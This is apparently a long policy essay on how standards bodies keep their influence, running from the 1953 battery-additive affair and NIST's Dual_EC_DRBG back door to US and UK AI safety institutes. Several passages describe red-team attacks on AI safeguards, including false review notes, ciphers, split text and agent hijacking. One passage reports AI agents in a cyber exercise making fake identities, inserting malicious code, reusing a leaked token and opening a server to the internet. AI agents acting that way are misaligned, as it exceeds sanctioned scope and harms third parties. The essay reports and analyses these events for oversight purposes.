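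The academy's eleven reviewers called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and judged the additive "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). Weeks kept Astin as director, and he stayed until 1969. But at about the same time, the Post Office cancelled the fraud order because it couldn't prove Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone. It also cited the Senate committee's view that the science was still open. Ritchie promised to "pour this material in every battery in the United States".

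The Bureau kept its director but lost the enforcement decision that its tests had supported. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory rather than a factual one, which seems right. Scientists defended the Bureau's independence because they trusted its methods and had a stake in how politicians treated government science. But the Post Office also needed the Senate's confidence, which the academy's report didn't win.

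The Bureau also lost 2,000 staff to new military laboratories, and NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of its official history, lists the affair as one cause. The Bureau's testing for regulators had cost only about $25,000 a year, or 0.05% of its budget.

The chapter traces the National Bureau of Standards' trouble to publishing findings about commercial products. The Bureau generally avoided naming brands without the manufacturer's consent, and earlier superiors had intervened when it named them. In 1945 its director, Edward Condon, wrote to two magazines to correct their praise for a waterproof paint called Aquella, and the Bureau sent copies of the letter to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. The commerce secretary retracted the letter after Georgia's governor complained on behalf of would-be distributors. In April 1953 the Bureau's *Report on Battery Additives*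 (1953) carried a notice that only the Commerce Department could release it. The scientists' campaign saved the 1953 director's job, but it didn't give the Bureau a legal right to publish.

Astin's personality may have helped too. Martin describes him as a dutiful civil servant who was quiet about his politics and liked even by hostile senators. Condon, an outspoken liberal, had left in 1951 after years of attacks during the Red Scare. If he had still been in charge, the same tests and allies might not have been enough.

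### A suspected back door in a NIST standard

The 2013 episode was different because the main threat to NIST's reputation was its own work. Encryption depends on random numbers, since anyone who can predict the numbers behind a secret key can work out the key. Computers usually produce these numbers with a generator, a program that calculates a long stream of random-looking numbers from a secret value. In 2006 NIST recommended four generators in Special Publication 800-90. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and breaks other people's codes.

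Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. At each step the generator has a secret number, s. It outputs most of the digits of the point sQ as its random number and uses sP to produce its next secret number. An outsider who sees sQ can't feasibly work out s.

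But somebody who chose P and Q together could have kept a number d for which P = dQ. That person can multiply the output by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the attacker the generator's next secret number, which is enough to predict everything the generator produces from then on. The generator leaves 16 binary digits out of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output, which is easy for a computer. Nobody else can tell from P and Q whether anyone has d.

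Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse the NSA of keeping such a number, but NIST had published no convincing account of where the points came from. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. The generator was also much slower than the other three, so there was little technical reason to choose it, but NIST kept it in the standard. The security company RSA had already made it the default in one of its toolkits, and press reports in December 2013 claimed that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a related contract. RSA denied intending to weaken its products.

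In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped the generator from a revised draft in April 2014 and finished the revision in 2015. The NSA has never admitted to keeping d, so the back door is still only suspected, although the mathematics proves that one was possible. Michael Wertheimer, a former research director at the NSA, wrote in 2015 that the agency's continued support for the generator after 2007 was "regrettable".

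A later break-in showed that the design was dangerous, because anyone who managed to change the constant Q could use a back door built for one government. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. An intruder had replaced Juniper's own version of Q with another, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' private connections.

NIST asked outside experts to review its methods, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. In 2014 the reviewers advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA. In 2016 NIST published rules for developing cryptographic standards, in which it committed to seeking public comment and recording who had contributed.

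The best evidence of reform is how NIST chose its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It invited proposals in 2016, accepted 69 from teams around the world, and let outsiders attack them for years. In 2022 researchers broke two prominent candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, with ordinary computers. NIST published its first three standards only in August 2024. Because the competition was open, NIST learned about these flaws before asking anyone to adopt the designs, though this didn't guarantee that the winners were secure.

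In late November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-generated quantum attack on some lattice problems, from the same family of mathematics as two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 3 December NIST stated that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A bank that is replacing its encryption and deciding whether to believe NIST can compare this statement with the findings of a separate panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which also concluded that the attack doesn't break the two standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, so neither assessment rules out later problems. But the bank is in a much better position than somebody who asked in 2007 where the points in Dual_EC_DRBG came from, when only NIST or the NSA could answer.

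Open reform only partly explains why NIST kept its position. Companies that sold encryption to the federal government needed NIST-approved methods both before and after the 2013 scandal. Some developers did turn to designs from elsewhere, such as Curve25519, which NIST added to its recommendations in 2023, but the certification rules gave NIST time to repair its reputation. An AI institute with no comparable hold on buyers would have less time.

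### The AI institute under pressure

When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulations, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute actually had no power to limit anyone, and its voluntary agreements and testing survived the change.

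Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the institute, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science. The department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always temporary. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but hadn't by early November.

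The larger change came with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyber attacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also required the same agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

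NIST is only consulted on the design of the process and the framework, and the order doesn't list NIST among the bodies the NSA must consult when deciding on a model. After Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST's reviewers wanted the reverse, with the NSA giving advice and NIST deciding whether to accept it.

A week after the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to pause public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from The Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. Some officials apparently thought the order gave a new group the work the institute was already doing. The institute was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside government.

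The pause outlasted the drafting of the framework. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research. The one partial exception came in late October, when the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through its partnership with the institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark is useful to other testers, but releasing it through a private partner is a much smaller step than publishing the government's own assessment of a named model.

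The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, and its place in government was changing too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, its science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two to help manage the institute. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

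Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and an informal reporting line doesn't prove that anyone has altered a finding. But outsiders would find such a change very hard to detect while the institute isn't publishing.

### The case for secrecy

There is a good security argument for classifying some of this work. A detailed cyber benchmark shows which kinds of attack the government can recognise and which it might miss. Criminals could also use test results to learn which model is best at finding flaws in a given type of software. These concerns became much more pressing in 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used programs faster than defenders could fix them. The NSA knows more than NIST about how hostile governments would use that ability.

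Supporters also see the order as a step towards proper oversight. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien welcome its combination of classified tests and closer work with industry, though their colleagues also want tests for biological and other dangers, and a role for independent evaluators. Trump refused to sign an earlier draft, which had a 90-day access period, because he feared it would slow American companies.

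The critics' best reply is that a tester can keep its questions secret and still publish the scores. NIST has withheld its face recognition photos for years while publishing every vendor's error rates. An AI tester could withhold the exploits and publish a broad rating, the test date, the model version and any important limits. Even a broad rating might help an attacker choose between models, so the government could delay it until the developer had added safeguards. That risk would justify delaying particular reports, but not a general halt that also covers, for example, findings about Chinese models that anyone can already download.

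Ted Budd, a Republican senator, used those models to argue for publication. In a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's role but pointed out that the institute's public reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in its models. He asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". This request from a political ally is more awkward for the administration than criticism from its opponents, because the halt also deprives the administration of findings that support its China policy.

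In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark hides useful information from adversaries. But she objects that journalists, academics and many security professionals won't know where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, and the government will share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model crossed the threshold.

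The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the concern that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These seem to be the most practical proposals, because they would add an outside check without releasing the tests. The public would still have to rely on people with security clearances, as users of Dual_EC_DRBG did.

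Another reason for a check is that the NSA is a potential user of powerful hacking models as well as a judge of them. Mitchell cites a report that it was already using Mythos in April. There is no evidence that this has biased an assessment, but Dual_EC_DRBG showed that an agency with both defensive and offensive duties can give advice that outsiders have good reason to doubt, even when much of its work is excellent.

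### Would closeness to the White House help?

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Congress allocated the institute no more than $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

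Prominence would also matter, because a developer is more likely to respond to an office that has the president's attention. The White House has been willing to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities. The institute's tests could have more effect than any published report if they informed decisions like that.

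There is little sign of the money so far. The June order relied on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for several of the new tasks. An adviser who is close to one person also tends to gain influence with that person and lose it with everyone else. If Bimber is right that experts stay neutral when they have to serve both parties, having an institute report to the White House weakens its incentive to stay neutral, whatever the integrity of its staff. A hospital, a foreign government or a future administration would all have some reason to wonder whether the institute had withheld an inconvenient result.

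I think the trade might be worth making for urgent security work, where the government is the main user and speed matters more than public confidence. It is a bad trade for an agency that hopes to influence buyers and courts, because they can rely only on what they can read.

### Which protections worked

The three bodies had different protections when trouble came.

| | Bureau of Standards, 1953 | NIST's cryptography work, 2013 | US AI institute, 2025–26 |
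|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | An act of Congress and a visiting committee | The same, with a duty to consult the NSA | None of its own; it is a unit of NIST |
| Scientific allies | National societies, the academy and nearly 400 staff | Cryptographers who exposed the flaw and advised on reform | Policy groups and some researchers |
| Industry support | Many industrialists, but not Ritchie's satisfied customers | Firms that needed certified products | OpenAI has asked for a stronger, better-funded institute |
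| Open process | An outside review of the tests | Weak before 2013, much stronger afterwards | Public reports until June 2026 |

Scientific allies helped the most in 1953, but they had unusual leverage because Weeks couldn't risk losing hundreds of people who worked on military projects. Staff at the AI institute could threaten to resign too, but the administration has already given the NSA the lead on cyber testing, so losing them might hurt it much less. Many could also find better-paid work at the companies they test.

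Industry support has not protected the institute's publications either. Leading developers had worked with the institute since the Biden administration, and OpenAI called for strengthening it about a week before the halt became public. Developers share the public's interest in funding the institute because they can value a competent government tester and want to avoid a patchwork of others, but their interests may differ on publication because they can get these benefits without the public seeing the results.

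Congress could protect the institute now by establishing it in law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte that would do this and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, ten times the 2026 allocation, but withdrew the amendment so that members could settle the figure later. Authorisation alone wouldn't fund the institute, because Congress has to appropriate the money separately each year.

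The bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or rename the institute, and the unanimous vote shows support in both parties. But the Bureau had a statute in 1953, and Weeks could still demand its director's resignation and decide when its report came out. The Office of Technology Assessment also had a statute, and Congress closed it in 1995 by cutting off its money. To protect the institute's influence, a law would need to set rules for publication. It could require a public summary of each evaluation by a fixed deadline, let officials withhold specific details for security reasons, and make them report each decision to withhold to Congress. Officials could still be overcautious, but they would have to defend each decision and could no longer stop all the reports with one instruction.

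## What AI safety institutes have changed so far

Protecting the institutes' right to publish is worthwhile only if their work affects what developers and buyers do. So far it has mainly affected safeguards. Testers at the US and British institutes found ways around the protections on OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and the companies fixed the flaws, in one case within a business day. There is no public record of an institute's finding delaying a release. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has been incorporated into law more than any other NIST document on AI, but it was published in January 2023, before any AI safety institute existed.

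### From two testing agreements to five

The US institute's 2024 memoranda covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. All five let the government test models before and after release.

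The testers can work in classified environments and study models with reduced or missing safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. They need these versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. The institute also chairs a taskforce on national security testing, which started with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

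These agreements count as voluntary adoption, the second of the four grades of influence. They are a fairly good result, since three more developers signed up under an administration that had been expected to turn the institute away from safety. But an agreement only gives testers an opportunity to test, without obliging the developer to act on their findings.

The US institute published two of its early evaluations too late for customers to use them when deciding whether to adopt the models at launch. In November 2024 it reported that its testers had used publicly available jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, to make Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet give answers that the model's safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic had released the model about four weeks earlier. The next report, on OpenAI's o1, came out on 18 December, 13 days after the full release,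 according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). The developers may have seen the results sooner.

In April 2026, according to Digital Today, the British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of the institute's hardest set of cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how one unfamiliar program functioned, a task the institute thought might take a human expert about 12 hours. A bank's security team can use that result to judge how quickly attackers may soon be able to move. The report is useful agenda-setting, the weakest grade, but there's no sign that it changed GPT-5.5.

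### Flaws found and fixed

The best evidence that the institutes have directly affected developers comes from two company accounts published on 12 September 2025. One, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. CAISI's team had early access to learn how the system worked, and attacked it again after its release that July.

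The team found two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. At first the testers thought the flaws were useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. This attack worked about half the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried three times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

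OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them. The testers had found them after the product's release, so the fix protected users from further exposure but couldn't have delayed the launch.

The British institute got involved earlier, in May 2025, when it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those planned for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again.

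The British team produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained its classifiers, the programs that detect prohibited material. VentureBeat reports that red teams, testers who act as attackers, found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI's engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch. The British institute therefore probably changed the version that customers received, though nobody has said it changed the launch date.

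Anthropic gave both institutes access to several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask its models and what the models answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists these results:

| What the testers did | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| Added false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the material | Patched the flaw |
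| Encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack |
| Disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless | Made targeted changes to its filters |
| Built software that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

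The second row is the most impressive, because a developer can patch a single exploit without fixing the underlying weakness. Some of these discoveries came before the models' release and others after.

Nearly all the detail comes from the companies themselves. The AI Security Institute referred readers to the two companies' accounts in a statement published the same day, and press reports such as CyberScoop's drew on them. Companies have much more reason to describe flaws they have fixed than flaws they have left alone. Still, the accounts are specific enough to be credible, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a successful attack on its own product.

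It's less clear how much the institutes added to what other testers would have found. SecurityWeek reported that Zenity, a private security company, told OpenAI about a different flaw in its agents on 4 June 2026, and that OpenAI fixed it by 8 June. So a quick response doesn't show that OpenAI was deferring to a government. The institutes probably contribute more where testers need secret knowledge. For example, few private firms could judge which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous. Anthropic developed a classifier for such conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, and has deployed it on Claude. That agency isn't an AI safety institute, so its success is better evidence for the value of government expertise than for placing that expertise in any particular agency.

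These fixes go beyond voluntary adoption of a tool, because developers changed their products in response to specific findings. They also partly qualify for the highest grade, a measured outcome. By the end of the 2025 work, the British institute thought OpenAI's safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded. This is evidence that misuse became harder, but nobody has measured whether it became less common.

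### A release that OpenAI delayed itself

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this view after running its own evaluations, and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its own policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

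OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger protections. OpenAI's launch document, *Safety overview* (2026), credits "internal and external jailbreak testing" but names no institute. Government testers may well have contributed, and the institutes' years of evaluations may have helped make such thresholds normal. But the best-documented recent delay happened because a company applied its own policy to its own results.

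An institute did change OpenAI's testing plans that summer, though not in the way it intended. On 25 July the British institute began an exercise in which AI agents had to break into three simulated networks. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, but didn't tell them what they were allowed to do online. It later identified 19 unsanctioned actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that these included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

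In its account of third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) attributes two of the actions to its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and opened a server in its test environment to the internet. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions of outside tests. It also planned to bring together national institutes, other developers and independent testers to improve shared practice. An institute's mistake thus helped make the safety of testing an issue for the industry. Institutes depend on developers for access, and could lose some of it if incidents like this keep happening.

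### The AI Risk Management Framework in law

Like the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sorts the work into functions and sets no pass mark. It has four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying a system's uses and risks), Measure, and Manage. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

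The framework's most ambitious legal role was in Colorado, where a 2024 act required organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the "guidance and standards set forth in the latest version" of NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or a comparable framework. A firm that found and corrected a violation could also cite compliance with one of these frameworks as part of its defence.

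But businesses objected to the act's cost and breadth. Colorado's legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 lawmakers turned to replacing it with a narrower law on automated decisions, so the defence has probably protected nobody. A citation of NIST's work lasts only as long as the law that contains it, and this law was unpopular for reasons unrelated to NIST.

Texas has had a safe harbour in force since January 2026, but it is weak. A defendant can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A firm that discovers the violation through adversarial testing or user feedback can use the defence without following any framework. The Texas act also mainly bans intentional misconduct, such as building a system to encourage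 self-harm, and gives firms 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

The defence Texas gives firms that comply with NIST's document adds very little to L in the adoption condition. The highest penalty for a single violation that a firm can't correct is $200,000. If a firm has a 1% chance of having to pay it, the defence is worth at most $2,000, which wouldn't pay for a serious review of even one AI system. In Texas, NIST's document is on the edge of the third grade, de facto binding, because the law rewards compliance but rarely makes non-compliance expensive.

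Montana's 2025 law is more direct but covers few firms. It requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that considers NIST's framework, the ISO standard or another recognised framework. This is easy to meet, since an operator can read the document and decide to do something else.

Federal support has been unstable. The Biden administration's 2024 guidance pointed agencies to the framework, but the Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025. Three months later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a page last updated in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a version on critical infrastructure.

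Contracts were the most important channel for NIST's security requirements, and AI has no equivalent yet. A defence law passed in December 2025 requires the Defense Department to develop security requirements for AI suppliers by extending its existing cybersecurity rules. If the department does so, NIST will probably have a large influence on what AI companies must do. But that influence would come through documents on protecting computer systems, and a supplier could meet all of their requirements and still sell a model that helps people make weapons.

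### NIST's new platform and guidance

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, could eventually influence buyers more directly. It grades models in selected areas on data that NIST provides only for this purpose, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). As in its face recognition tests, NIST keeps the data hidden and attaches names to the scores.

So far it has had no demonstrated effect. The face recognition scores gained much of their influence when customers began to demand them, which has not happened here yet. NIST also has to choose tasks that matter to buyers. A hospital comparing two AI assistants would learn little from a general score if neither had been tested on medical records.

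The US institute can still publish methods, despite the halt to its reports on models. NIST's draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* explains how to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. If 10 of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 25 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The institute has also published key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. An auditor or regulator could cite both documents, which makes them better candidates for the third grade than an evaluation of a single model, which will soon be out of date.

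### State laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for the largest frontier developers, and these laws create openings for the institutes' work.

California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and how it uses third parties to assess its models. The state can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

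The California law doesn't name the US institute or any of its documents in this requirement. Each developer writes its own framework and decides which standards to incorporate, so the law mainly holds companies to their own promises. That could still help an institute indirectly. If a company promised in its framework to submit every major model for government testing, state law would require it to keep that promise. The company could amend the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

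California's incident-reporting rules provide a second opening. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They can instead follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards if the office designates it. NIST's incident practices would qualify only if they set such standards, but the law shows that legislators can provide for federal guidance before it exists.

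New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors will need methods that a company can't dismiss as one firm's opinion, and an institute that has published good ones by then could influence every audit.

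These laws do not yet raise the institutes' documents above the first grade, and federal politics may prevent them from doing so. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department, the US institute's parent department, to identify state laws it considered onerous, so the department may oppose some of the laws that could give the institute's work legal force.

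### The White House accord

The federal government's alternative is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that each company should have under the accord: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

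The accord creates no new legal requirements. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called the accord morally binding and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

In early December the companies agreed to two sets of deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait a year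 for the first report.

The companies will write the controls, and the accord has them meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The long extracts in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) mention neither NIST nor its institute. An auditor assesses whether each company's controls operate as intended, so a company that intends to investigate alerts within an hour and one that intends to do so within a month could both pass.

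Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, rightly asks who will audit the AI auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from demand for accreditation. A consultant was able to expose the defence contractor MORSECORP's inflated security score only because NIST had already written a detailed standard for all such firms.

The US institute does not run the accord's working group, though it seems the obvious body to supply such a standard for AI, since NIST calls it industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the group with Sean Cairncross. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the system through which developers will report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

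The timing is also poor. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Comments on NIST's draft about uplift close on 22 February, three weeks after the companies are due to have their minimum standards in place. The companies can use the draft anyway, but they will have made their first choices before NIST has heard all the criticism of it.

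The accord is therefore only a possible way for the institutes to influence industry. It would give them actual influence if the companies or their auditors adopted the US institute's methods as a common minimum, and more if Congress later wrote that minimum into law.

### The institutes in Asia

The AI safety institutes of India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea work mostly on guidance, research and methods, and have published much less about individual models than those of Britain or the United States. No large developer seems to have publicly described changing a model because of the four institutes' findings.

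India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research bodies. National guidelines issued that November rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and give the institute a role in testing, research and advice. This place in government policy meets the first grade at most. India's huge number of AI users might give the country some bargaining power over developers, but India has not yet made sales or government contracts depend on the institute's tests.

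Japan's institute produced two practical guides in September 2024, one on what to evaluate in an AI system and the other on how to test it by attacking it. Japanese and US officials also mapped the terms in Japan's business guidelines to those in NIST's framework, so a company working in both countries can reuse some of its paperwork. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for ignoring such guidance, so firms will follow the guidance mainly if they find it useful or if customers ask them to.

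Singapore has done more on testing. Its institute helped lead joint exercises with other countries' institutes, including tests in ten languages that found safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. These tests are valuable because developers do much of their safety work in English, but they don't show whether any developer then improved its safeguards in Malay or Telugu.

The clearest adoption by buyers in Singapore came through a different body, the AI Verify Foundation, which the government's media and technology regulator set up. In 2025 the foundation matched 17 organisations that were using AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations tested real applications, such as tools for hospitals and banks, instead of the underlying models. This is voluntary adoption of testing, the second grade. It reached people who could decide whether to put a system into use, though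 all of them had volunteered.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a public electronics research laboratory. The institute is now in a stronger position than the other three because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute and imposes safety duties on developers of very large models. The government has promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, so companies have had little reason yet to treat the institute's guidance as binding. Once fines begin, developers that must show they have assessed their risks will want to know which tests the ministry accepts, and the institute is well placed to write those tests.

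## Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

The older agencies owed some of their influence to favourable circumstances. Euro NCAP could buy the cars it crashed, NIST could spend a year drafting a framework without the subject changing much, and many defence contractors couldn't afford to lose their largest customer. AI safety institutes can count on few of these advantages. The difference is greatest when an institute tests a company's most capable model before release, and much smaller when it writes guidance or tests products already on sale.

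### Getting hold of the model

The IPCC assesses published research and climate data that other scientists can mostly check for themselves. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, and the National Transportation Safety Board can demand a company's records. But a frontier AI developer controls every copy of an unreleased model and decides who may test it, for how long, and what testers may publish.

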